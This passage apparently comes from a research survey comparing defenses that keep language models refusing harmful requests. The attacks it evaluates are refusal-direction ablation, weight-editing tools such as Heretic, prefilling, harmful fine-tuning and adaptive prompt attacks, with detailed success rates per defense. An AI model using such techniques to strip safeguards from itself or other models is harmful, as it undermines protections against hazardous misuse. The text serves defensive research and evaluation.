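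The same paper contains a rare test of what happens when an attacker retrains the model. The researchers took models trained to forget hazardous knowledge and retrained them repeatedly on two relevant examples. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance, or 59.9% if the forgetting had included latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training slowed the attack but was far from stopping it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that it removes harmful circuitry.

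### The old direction and the new one

DeepRefusal is the first defense here whose developers attacked it with both the original model's refusal direction and, evidently, one fitted to the hardened model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, compute the direction once, before training. During training, they select each layer with probability p, then remove the direction from each token in a selected layer with probability p. At p = 0.5, a given token loses the direction at a given layer a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model has to switch to a refusal.

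Their experiment with different values of p, run on Llama-3 8B, gives the clearest evidence in this section of why the refitted attack matters. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench.

| p | Success with the original direction | Success with a refitted direction | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
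| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, a developer who tested only the original direction would have reported that the attack's success rate fell from 76.6% to 11.1%. An attacker who spent a few minutes computing a new direction would still have succeeded about three times in four, so the defense appears to have relocated the weakness. Raising p to 0.5 stopped both attacks on this model, and raising it further did little except increase refusals of harmless prompts.

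The same setting worked on some models but not others. On Llama-2 7B with p = 0.5, attacks using the original direction never succeeded, but attacks using a refitted direction succeeded 36.9% of the time. On Gemma 7B, both rates were close to zero. Xie and colleagues give no refitted result for Mistral, where an attack that disguises requests as computer code still worked 73.5% of the time. Their summary figure, a reduction in attack success of about 95%, does not reflect these differences between models.

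With the defense, Llama-3 lost almost nothing on MMLU and about three points in mathematics, but its MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.27, so most of that loss comes from the data. The paper also reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's mathematics score from 75.44 to 42.84. But it lists the same mathematics and MMLU scores for Llama-3 and Mistral with circuit breakers, so one pair is probably a copying error.

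Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. A refitted attack succeeded against that version 75.8% of the time. They say the recomputed direction was unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. If so, removing it would not have simulated an attack. The opposite happened in Balcan and colleagues' linear model, where training against the previous round's attack was the mistake. The 75.8% rate is also hard to reconcile with the 10.4% attack success rate that Yu and colleagues report for ReFAT, though the two teams used different data and settings.

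*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a different approach, extended refusal, which fine-tunes a model to spread refusal over many token positions. An ordinary refusal is usually settled in the first few words. Spreading it out leaves an attacker no single point at which to suppress it. But ablation removes a direction at every token, so the extra positions help only if some of them carry the decision to refuse in another form.

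### Defenses against retraining, and ART

Some developers of open models worry more about retraining than about ablation. A safeguard called TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterward. Another, SEAM, adjusts the weights so that learning harmful answers damages the model's other abilities. Both are based on the assumption that an attacker has to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

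SEAM did little to stop ablation. Across three sets of harmful requests, ablation succeeded on 73% to 96% of requests with SEAM, compared with 85% to 97% for an undefended Llama-3.1 8B. TAR reduced this to 26% to 62%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points, from 68. Another table in the paper gives ablation's success rate against TAR on one of the three sets as 77% instead of 33%, so the low figures may overstate TAR's protection.

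These rates assume a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried ablation at each of 32 layers with three strengths and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 combinations worked. One combination picked at random succeeded against SEAM only 4% or 5% of the time. The combination that did best on separate requests succeeded 58% of the time on one set and 84% on another, but only 8% on the third. With ten combinations chosen this way, the attacker succeeded at least 70% of the time on all three sets.

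Kuo and colleagues built ART, short for abliteration-resistant tuning. During training, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and removes each in turn. It finds the layer where removal most helps the model produce harmful text, then changes the weights to make that text less likely when the direction is removed. ReFAT and DeepRefusal teach the model to keep refusing under ablation, whereas ART tries to make the ablated model less able to produce harmful text.

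They then repeated the whole attack on the hardened models. The table shows percentage success rates for Gemma 3 1B on one set of requests.

| Existing safeguard | Ablation without ART | Ablation with ART | Ablation and prefilling with ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 49 | 67 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 | 68 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 | 56 |

ART made ablation less successful in every case, but ablation still worked about half the time or more. On Llama-3.1 8B, ART lowered ablation's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. The best combination tested was ART with TAR, against which ablation succeeded 67% of the time and harmful fine-tuning 43%.

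ART raised Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11%, but adding it to TAR cut such refusals from 13.5% to 5%. The Gemma runs lasted only 200 steps of four examples each, and Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt, so longer training might work better. They doubt that defending refusal alone can close the gap, because the harmful knowledge stays in the model.

### Giving the attacker a false direction

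The attacks so far all compute a difference of averages. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, try to corrupt that calculation. Their defense, DDO, rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When a request activates the refusal direction, these neurons add a large signal at right angles to that direction. The attacker then measures mostly this decoy signal and removes it.

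Take r = (3, 4) again, and suppose the decoy adds 50 units along (0.8, −0.6) to every harmful request. The two averages now differ by

$$(3, 4) + (40, -30) = (43, -26)$$

which has a cosine of only 0.1 with r. If the attacker removes this direction from a bare refusal signal of (3, 4), 99% of the signal's strength along r survives.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on this overlap. For a decoy perpendicular to the refusal direction,

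$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\text{refusal part of the remaining difference}}{\text{decoy strength} - \text{size of the remaining difference}}$$

The remaining difference is the part of the gap between the averages that the decoy doesn't account for. In the example, it is just the refusal signal, which has length 5, so a decoy of strength 50 gives a bound of 5/(50 − 5), or 0.11. An attacker may remove several directions, so the defender may want several decoys. But if the total strength is fixed, each of k equal decoys gets only 1/√k of it. With eight decoys, each has a strength of 17.7, and the bound rises to 0.39. The defender therefore has to choose between strong protection against a simple attack and weaker protection against a broader one.

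A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. At the layer where the attacker measured the difference between the averages, removing that difference still moves both to the same point, however big the decoy. The defense therefore has to rely on differences that the averages don't capture, or on later layers writing the refusal signal again without an equally large decoy beside it. The design may help later layers do this, because the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal component. Once an early ablation has shrunk that component, the decoy shrinks faster, and directions computed beforehand no longer fit. In the paper's tests, purely linear alternatives to DDO failed once the attacker recomputed the direction, with attack success rates of 68% to 92%.

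DDO reduced the success rate of a standard attack, refitted to the hardened model, from 85.1% to 1.8% on Llama-3 8B and kept it at or below 8% on five other model families. The researchers also tried Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for the most effective edit to the weights. Over 200 trials, its highest success rate was 88.7% on the original model and 18% on the model hardened with DDO. Heretic still reached 85.3% against ReFAT.

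The third attack computes a direction, removes it, computes a new one from what is left, and repeats this up to eight times. It succeeded 65% of the time. Russinovich describes this as re-estimation "restoring" the attack's success, but the 18% comes from Heretic, run against a version of the defense with one decoy neuron per layer, while the 65% comes from the repeated attack, run against a version designed to resist the removal of up to eight directions. The repeated attack succeeded more than half the time against every defense in the comparison, including 58% to 75% of the time against three that fine-tune the model, ReFAT and circuit breakers among them.

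The one-decoy version lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by a little over a point and its MT-Bench score by half a point. Its compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. An extra correction raised compliance to 99.2% but also raised Heretic's success rate by four points. One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, although finding good settings for a new model takes several runs. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could harden models before distributing them. But they assume that the attacker has no copy of the undefended model, which is not true of most models already in circulation. They also exclude attackers who fine-tune.

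Such figures can't be reliably compared across papers. Ablation overcame the refusals of a Llama-3 8B model with latent adversarial training 6.8% of the time in Muhamed and colleagues' test, 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues'. Over-refusal may explain part of the gap, since Muhamed and colleagues' copy complied with only 20.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Yu and colleagues reported 98.0%. The teams also used different judges and different versions of the attack, and may not have tested the same copy of the model.

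### Letting the attacker succeed

Fool's Gold aims to make an attacked model untrustworthy rather than to protect its refusal. Russinovich, who also worked on the multi-turn study of circuit breakers, trains a model to behave normally until someone ablates its refusal direction, and then to answer hazardous requests fluently but wrongly. An attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones gains little from either.

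A harmless experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to open its replies to certain prompts with a marker phrase. When the training ran under simulated ablation, the model produced the marker in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% afterward. When the same training ran on the unmodified model, the figures were 78.31% before the attack and 0.14% afterward.

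The defense replaces the marker with answers that look competent but contain a critical error. After a short imitation stage, the trainer repeatedly attacks the current model, samples its answers, and uses a judging model to teach it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones. The trainer recomputes the refusal direction every 100 steps. Separate training terms train the unattacked model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers.

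Russinovich was stricter than usual about refitting, fitting a new attack to every hardened model and measuring the defense only after that attack had demonstrably removed refusal. Seven of the eight models, which came from five families, met targets set in advance. A judge looked for fatal flaws in the models' answers to hazardous requests kept out of training. A flaw was fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The judge found one in 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers, 27 to 84 percentage points more than when the same models were attacked without the defense. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20%.

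An attacker can ask the same question many times and keep the details that recur, since false ones should vary more. Comparing 64 answers recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, where the defense clearly failed against this attack. Each percentage is out of 24 prompts. Qwen3-14B held up better because it often repeated the same false detail, which the comparison then favored. Even on Qwen3-14B, an attacker who could check every detail, but not supply missing ones, got a fully correct procedure for 41.7% of prompts. The fake weak spots that Wu and colleagues proposed are also vulnerable to an attacker who can check answers, but here checking an answer in the real world may be slow and expensive.

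Retraining gave mixed results on Qwen3-14B. Rewarding the attacked model for compliance left more than half its answers fatally flawed, because false answers earned the reward too. Fine-tuning it on the answers of another uncensored model cut the flaw rate from 83.4% to 29.5%. But an attacker with that other model already has a source of answers, and the fine-tuned model still got fewer details right than an attacked Qwen3-14B with no defense.

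The defense had little measured effect on ordinary users. Refusal rates stayed within two percentage points of the original, and no model that passed lost more than two points in grade-school mathematics. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, whose rate of specific wrong answers to a set of harmless questions about laboratory protocols rose by about five percentage points. People who download an ablated copy without knowing about the defense could also receive confident falsehoods, including wrong procedures that are unsafe. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' flawed answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of undefended models' flawed answers.

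The defense does nothing against jailbreaks written as prompts, because it responds only to changes in the weights or activations. It also fails completely if the original model is public, since an attacker can ablate the original instead. An ordinary attack success rate would not show the defense's effect, because a judge that checks only for compliance counts these attacked models as jailbroken almost 100% of the time.

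## The same defenses under attacks their authors did not choose

The people who build a defense also choose the attacks, the judge and the competing defenses for its first test, which is partly why the figures so far are hard to compare. Brugere and colleagues reviewed the published tests of earlier defenses against ablation and found that each defense had faced at most one ablation attack. In November 2026 they reported a much wider comparison, with seven defenses, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They developed one of the seven defenses, INSEP, so only the other six faced attacks chosen by outsiders.

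### Seven defenses and five attacks

Four of those six are ReFAT, ART, latent adversarial training and circuit breakers. The fifth, AMRA, replaces the activations that signal refusal with random ones and edits later parts of the model to recognize the replacements. The sixth, Booster, defends against harmful fine-tuning by training a model so that a simulated step of harmful training makes less progress.

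Four of the five attacks edit the weights. The first ablates the difference of means, the second removes the same direction but accounts for where harmless activations normally sit, the third removes several directions at once, and the fourth is Heretic. The fifth attack, prefilling, leaves the weights alone. Brugere and colleagues trained every defense three times on every model. On each trained copy, they ran three of the attacks three times and the other two once, which gives 33 harm measurements for each pairing of a defense with a model.

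INSEP spoils the estimate that the weight edits start from by lowering a measure called d. This is the squared gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, divided by their combined variance. The training recomputes the direction at every step, as an attacker would after every change to the model, and by default works on the layer that currently has the largest d.

Each step also draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart, since these are the hardest to blend together. Once the prompts are sorted along a single axis, the best subset of each group is always an unbroken run, so only 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs need checking, rather than every combination of about 10³⁷ subsets per group. Some terms preserve the model's ordinary behavior, and another trains it to refuse even after a compliant opening.

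### The score, worked through one row

The composite score is one minus the harm, times the lowest of the three behavioral measures, times the share of the MMLU score that the model keeps. AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B shows what each part does. Its harm scores under the five attacks were 0.046, 0.041, 0.064, 0.048 and 0.117, an average of 0.063. Only 53.8% of its replies were coherent, 52.7% addressed the question, and it accepted 67.0% of harmless requests. The lowest of the three counts, so the second factor is 0.527. Its MMLU score fell from 0.782 to 0.663, or 84.8% of the original. The composite is therefore

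$$0.937 \times 0.527 \times 0.848 \approx 0.419$$

The same model with no defense scored 0.470. AMRA cut average harm to about an eighth of the undefended level but still scored below the undefended model, because it badly damaged the model's other abilities. INSEP's average harm was 0.075, slightly higher than AMRA's, but it kept its other measures high and scored 0.865.

A harm score alone would have hidden this damage in several cases. Under plain ablation on Gemma-2-2B, AMRA's harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of its replies addressed the question. Circuit breakers scored about 0.01 on Mistral-7B, with 62% of replies coherent. INSEP can fail in the same way. When Brugere and colleagues removed the term that preserves helpful answers, harm fell below that of the full method, but average coherence dropped to 59%.

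Vague replies are harder to classify. Llama-3.2-1B defended with ART often replied that it did not understand the request but was happy to help. Across 500 harmful prompts, 163 such replies contained none of the stock phrases used to detect refusals. The researchers asked again after each one to check whether the model would comply. None of the follow-ups drew a harmful answer, and 159 drew the same sentence, so these replies look like the repetitive output of a degraded model rather than a sign that it was willing to help.

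### Average harm and maximum harm

The table gives the mean composite over the eight models, first averaging harm over the five attacks and then counting only the most harmful attack. AMRA's figures cover seven models because it doesn't fit the eighth model's architecture.

| Defense | Composite, average harm | Composite, maximum harm | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
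| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| No defense | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |

Average harm across the five attacks measures how broadly a defense works, while maximum harm measures what an attacker can get by trying all five and keeping the best result, which anyone with the weights can do. The two can differ widely. On Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training held harm to 0.002 under prefilling and 0.109 under one of the weight edits, but harm reached 0.862 under Heretic. The composite is 0.533 when harm is averaged across the attacks and 0.114 when only Heretic counts, which is lower than the undefended model's 0.145.

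Whether most of these defenses are worth having also depends on the choice between average and maximum harm. By average harm, ReFAT and AMRA are worse than no defense, and Booster is barely better. By maximum harm, which is the relevant measure for published weights, all six rivals beat the undefended model on average, though mostly by modest amounts. Undefended models look better by average harm because some of the attacks did poorly even on them. For example, plain ablation scored only 0.097 on an undefended Phi-4, while Heretic scored 0.840.

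Heretic was the strongest attack on every undefended model but one of the weaker ones against INSEP, with an average harm of 0.081, probably because it builds its edits from the difference of means that INSEP has blurred. Removing several local directions worked slightly better (0.113) because INSEP's training doesn't address them directly. INSEP was least effective on Mistral-7B, where harm ranged from 0.231 to 0.373. On Phi-4, it roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests, from about 10% to 22%.

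ReFAT's result is the most surprising. Yu and colleagues had found that it sharply reduced compliance under ablation, but in Brugere and colleagues' test, harm under plain ablation averaged 0.643 with ReFAT and 0.455 without it. Prefilling also became more effective, with its harm score on Qwen2.5-7B rising from 0.101 to 0.528. Hardening one route may have weakened another, as theory suggests can happen. But ReFAT also failed against the attack it trains on, so it may not have been reproduced properly. It has no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper and chose the training data themselves. Muhamed and colleagues' result is consistent with theirs, however, since Heretic usually overcame that ReFAT model too.

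### A contest run by one of the contestants

Brugere and colleagues designed the composite score that ranks their own defense, INSEP, first. INSEP also had the lowest average harm, so their role in designing the score matters less for first place than for the rest of the ranking. AMRA ranks last on the composite score but would rank second on harm alone.

The settings are a bigger concern. INSEP's training prompts were chosen partly by running the evaluation on one of the eight models, while the rivals ran at their published defaults, apart from an adjustment to ART's learning rate. AMRA and ART, like ReFAT, were also rebuilt from their papers. Five of the defenses did get an equal chance to improve, with 100 training runs each on Qwen2.5-7B. The best circuit-breaker model rose from 0.459 to 0.763, AMRA from 0.416 to 0.743 and ART from 0.607 to 0.730. None matched INSEP's default of 0.864,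 and INSEP's best run reached 0.949.

That search measured safety on only two of the five attacks, so it selected a circuit-breaker model that still had a harm score of 0.824 under plain ablation. The tuned AMRA model had no comparable weakness. Its composite score, recomputed from the most harmful attack, is about 0.73, close to the 0.776 that INSEP scores with default settings on the same model. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that much of the gap in the main table is due to settings.

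Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without the separability term and with randomly chosen prompts, leaving only the terms for refusing, answering and resisting a compliant opening. That version scored 0.692, compared with 0.878 for the full method and 0.471 for no defense. So a little over half of the improvement did not depend on hiding the refusal direction, and the reduced version still beat every rival at its default settings. The separability term helped mainly against edits to the weights. With it, harm fell from 0.430 to 0.052 under plain ablation and from 0.381 to 0.076 under Heretic.

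The attackers estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training prompts, which gave the defense an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. Removing the overlap made little difference in a smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, where harm was 0.033 for the defended model and 0.489 for the undefended one.

The highest harm score on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.328 when Brugere and colleagues let the attack read the direction at any of the last five tokens of a prompt. INSEP had trained only on the last token. They then trained a version that covered all five positions, which lowered the score to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps. They stopped testing there, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new version.

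Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches the hardened model for whatever direction best switches refusal off, without relying on averages. Such attacks already exist, and they could look for the structure on which an INSEP model's refusals still depend. Brugere and colleagues say they have made attacks that rely on estimation harder but have not ruled out every attacker.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

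All the attacks in that comparison were existing methods applied in the same way to every defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each of twelve published defenses and kept adapting it to that defense. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

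Of the twelve defenses, only circuit breakers work on the model's internal representations. Three of the others add instructions to the prompt, two train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate classifiers that screen text, and two use a hidden test meant to reveal an attack. Many of the twelve are aimed at prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as an email, turn it against its user. The study's results for the other eleven therefore provide little evidence about hardened features.

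To attack circuit breakers, Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts, rewarding it according to how the target responded. The attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Attacks in the developers' own tests had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, and the better text attacks that followed those tests had succeeded about half the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand, so a lenient judge does not explain the result.

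This rules out closure for circuit breakers against attackers who can write any prompt they like. It does not show how much effort the attack took, because the researchers assumed ample computing power and say they aimed to learn whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. Their 100% result is therefore compatible with Hughes's observation that circuit breakers force attackers to make more attempts. The researchers also took no measurements inside the model, so we don't know whether the prompts brought back the original harmful activations or avoided them.

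Their explanation for the failure fits circuit breakers badly. They group the method with defenses trained on a fixed set of known attacks, which an attacker can evade by using a different attack. But circuit breakers train the model on harmful answers rather than attacks, so the weakness is more likely the one the multi-turn experiments exposed.

According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training is known to give meaningful robustness only when it searches for the worst disturbance during training, and that robustness covers only the kinds of disturbance it searched. Latent adversarial training does this search inside the model's activations. In Brugere and colleagues' comparison, its average harm was 0.003 under prefilling and 0.506 under Heretic. Such uneven results are about what one would expect from a defense that protects only against the kinds of disturbance it searched.

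The other defenses at least show how much a fixed test can mislead. One that trains models to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a standard set of attacks and 96% of adapted ones. Against another, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defense worked and 95% of the time with them. Even these figures can understate how vulnerable a defense is, because on a subset of the tests the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by their scores, because they tested each one on the benchmark from its own paper.

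### Fifteen defenses against an attacker who keeps training

An attacker who has the weights may not need to adapt. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning when the attacker simply trains for longer than the defenses' designers did in their tests.

The fifteen defenses use different methods. Some train the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights or activations. RepNoise and one other scramble the activations behind harmful answers to leave an attacker less to build on. Another group simulates a short attack and prepares the model for what follows, and a few make the model lose general ability if it learns harmful behavior. In Zloczower and colleagues' analysis, they all assume a limited attacker, because the small changes have a maximum size and the simulated attacks end after a set number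 of steps. Once the model is released, a real attacker can exceed those limits. The guarantee in the min-max problem is limited in the same way.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen defenses to four models and attacked each combination at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 during training. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.372.

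The count of all 72 includes any increase, however small, and the smallest was 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. Under the most aggressive attack on Llama-3.1 8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness also started to climb over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses caused little delay, if any, in those runs.

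A few runs went better for the defender. A defense called VAA kept harmfulness on the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only 0.425 on general questions, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attack also lowered the model's general score from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a much less useful model. Other models lost no general ability when attacked. Under the most aggressive attack, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 on Llama-2 with a defense that disturbs activations during training, and the model's general score improved.

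Zloczower and colleagues did each run only once, with one set of harmful examples, and even their longest attack was limited, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not have lasted. They also did not test the two defenses that scramble internal representations, which are the closest of the fifteen to hardening a feature.

Kuo and colleagues tested RepNoise and four other defenses from the same field. All five made harmful fine-tuning less successful on Llama-3.1 8B, TAR most of all, but left the model open to ablation, so an attacker who finds fine-tuning slow can switch to ablation. Young reports that a persistent attacker's success rate is 79% to 98% against such defenses, compared with 99% when there is no defense.

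Brugere and colleagues tested the opposite switch, from weight edits to fine-tuning. They ran a short harmful fine-tune against their seven defenses on Llama-3.2-1B. The undefended model reached a harm score of 0.727. With INSEP it reached 0.717, and with the other six defenses it ended between 0.705 and 0.790. Under the most successful weight edit, scores for the same defenses had spanned 0.83. The researchers reasonably left fine-tuning out of the benchmark because it didn't distinguish between the defenses. For a developer about to publish weights, though, the result means that INSEP's advantage holds only against attackers who don't fine-tune the model.

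### Are newer releases harder to strip of refusals?

Everything so far concerns models that researchers hardened for an experiment. Companies also revise their safety training between releases, and the developer of Heretic has said that ordinary ablation increasingly fails on the latest models. Young's five pairs of older and newer releases test this claim. The table shows how many percentage points higher the newer release's refusal rate was on 972 harmful prompts, before any edit and after each of two kinds of edit. The first kind removes directions, and its results are averaged over several methods. The second doesn't estimate a direction.

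| Older and newer release | Before editing | After removing directions | After the edit without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Removing refusal did not become uniformly harder. The OLMo pair best fits the claim that it became harder, but the newer release was protected only from edits that remove directions. The two unedited models refused about equally often, and the newer one kept far more of its refusals when an attacker removed directions. With one method, the share rose from 3.6% on the older release to 65.0% on the newer. But the newer model refused only 10.8% of the prompts after the edit that did not use a direction,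 and a copy that someone else had edited and published refused 0.7%.

Gemma-4-31B is a more extreme case. After the simplest direction removal, it still refused 90.1% of the prompts, about as many as before. The other edit reduced refusals to 0.6%, so an auditor who used only the simplest removal would have wrongly called the model robust.

Several of the differences are unreliable. When Young repeated the search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, refusal shifted by a median of 9.4 points, and the 14.2-point increase in the last column disappeared. Young ran each method only once on most of the larger models. The results also depended on the prompts. Gemma's 4.7-point increase came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code that Young had compiled, and on the public test sets the newer model kept fewer refusals than the older one.

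Even if the difference were solid, its cause would be unclear, because the releases in a pair differ in size, architecture, training data and safety training, and Young had no version in which only one of these had changed. A newer model might keep refusing because its developer spread refusal over more directions, because later layers make up for the damage, or because the edit doesn't suit the architecture. Young didn't measure either of the first two.

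Some evidence supports the third. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before passing it on, which lets part of a removed direction survive. When Young corrected one method for this, refusal fell by a further 19.9 points on Gemma-4-31B but only 4.2 on Gemma-2-27B, so some of the newer model's apparent resistance was an unintended effect of its design. The corrected edit also lowered Gemma-4-31B's average capability by 21.4 points, which makes it less useful to an attacker. The same correction left a 57-point gap between the two OLMo models, and the cause of that gap is unknown.

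## Measurements inside hardened models: does the feature disappear, spread or move?

Researchers can't explain a result like the gap between the two OLMo models from attack success rates alone. A model that keeps refusing after ablation may have lost the feature the attack targets, spread refusal over more directions, or moved it to another layer. Researchers have to measure activations before and after hardening to tell these cases apart. Few have done so, and most of them worked with a single small model.

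### One model followed through adversarial training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, measured a model at several points during adversarial training. They trained Mistral-7B with R2D2, a method introduced with HarmBench. R2D2 maintains a pool of 180 attack prompts and, at each step, searches for nonsense suffixes that make a few of them work better on the current model. Training then makes harmful answers to such prompts less likely and a standard refusal more likely, while examples of ordinary conversation help keep the model useful. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on the conversations alone.

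The table tracks the R2D2 model across checkpoints, with all rates in percent. The researchers generated the fixed attacks once and replayed them at every checkpoint, but ran a new search for the refitted attacks at each one. The safe prompts come from XSTest. For the helpfulness column, annotators judged answers to 60 harmless requests.

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of refitted attacks | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers | Layer of the best refusal direction |
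|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | not tested | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | not tested | 100 | not tested | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 15.0 | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 0 |

The attack success rates of zero up to step 100 don't measure robustness, because the model also refused every safe prompt. As it started answering safe prompts again, the attacks began to work. By step 250, results from the fixed attacks already badly understated the danger from refitted ones.

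R2D2 may still have helped by step 500. Fixed attacks succeeded against the model 25.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the copy trained only on conversations, and the two gave clearly helpful answers about equally often (25.0% and 21.7%). But Lan and colleagues didn't refit the attacks to that copy, so we don't know whether R2D2 helped against an attacker who adapts.

### Where the refusal direction went

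At each checkpoint, the researchers computed the difference of means at the last five token positions and at many layers, excluding the final fifth of the network. They discarded any direction whose removal noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They then scored each remaining direction on whether adding it moved harmless activations toward refusal and whether removing it moved harmful ones toward compliance. The last column of the table gives the layer of the best-scoring direction, which jumped from late in the network to the very beginning.

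This matches Young's example of relocation, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The direction selected at layer 0 scored poorly, and its effect on the refusal side had dropped from about 0.97 to about 0.20. Harmful and harmless requests could still differ clearly in late layers, but removing those directions now disturbed harmless requests too much to pass the filter. So the cleanest direction to remove was in a different layer, which isn't quite the same as refusal moving.

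The comparison copy is also evidence against the idea that the move made the model robust. Its best direction had shifted to an early layer by step 50, yet the copy remained easy to attack throughout. Its main directions rotated further from their starting point, by up to 53 degrees at step 500, compared with 43 degrees under R2D2.

Removing the new direction unexpectedly made the R2D2 model refuse more. At step 500, this ablation cut the success of fixed attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions at the same layer stopped the attacks completely, but the model then refused 96.8% of safe prompts. Neither edit would help an attacker. However, these ablations acted at one layer, while the standard attack acts at every layer, and the researchers didn't test it on the hardened model.

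They also looked for signs that refusal had spread, using a measure called effective rank. Stack the differences of means from all the layers and positions, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of their total squared size that lie along each of their main directions. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If one direction holds 94.4% and another the remaining 5.6%, the effective rank is 1.24, and it stayed near that value throughout both training runs. Refusal therefore doesn't seem to have spread into many directions. But the measure compares averages from different places in the network, not individual requests. If fraud and weapons requests came to rely on different directions, each layer would still have a single average, and the effective rank might not change.

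### Latent adversarial training and a sharper direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama-2 7B: the original chat model, one trained against perturbed input embeddings, and one trained against perturbed activations at the fourth layer. The third used untargeted latent adversarial training, which predates the targeted form that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. The researchers had expected the perturbations to disperse the representation of refusal, making it harder to remove.

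The feature became more concentrated in the latent-trained model, but in two directions rather than one. Across 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, two directions explained about 74% of the variation in the activation differences (harmful minus harmless), compared with 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding-trained model. Most of the increase over the original came from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%, while the leading direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%.

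They then ablated refusal directions taken from different models. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The latent-trained model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-trained | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent-trained | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

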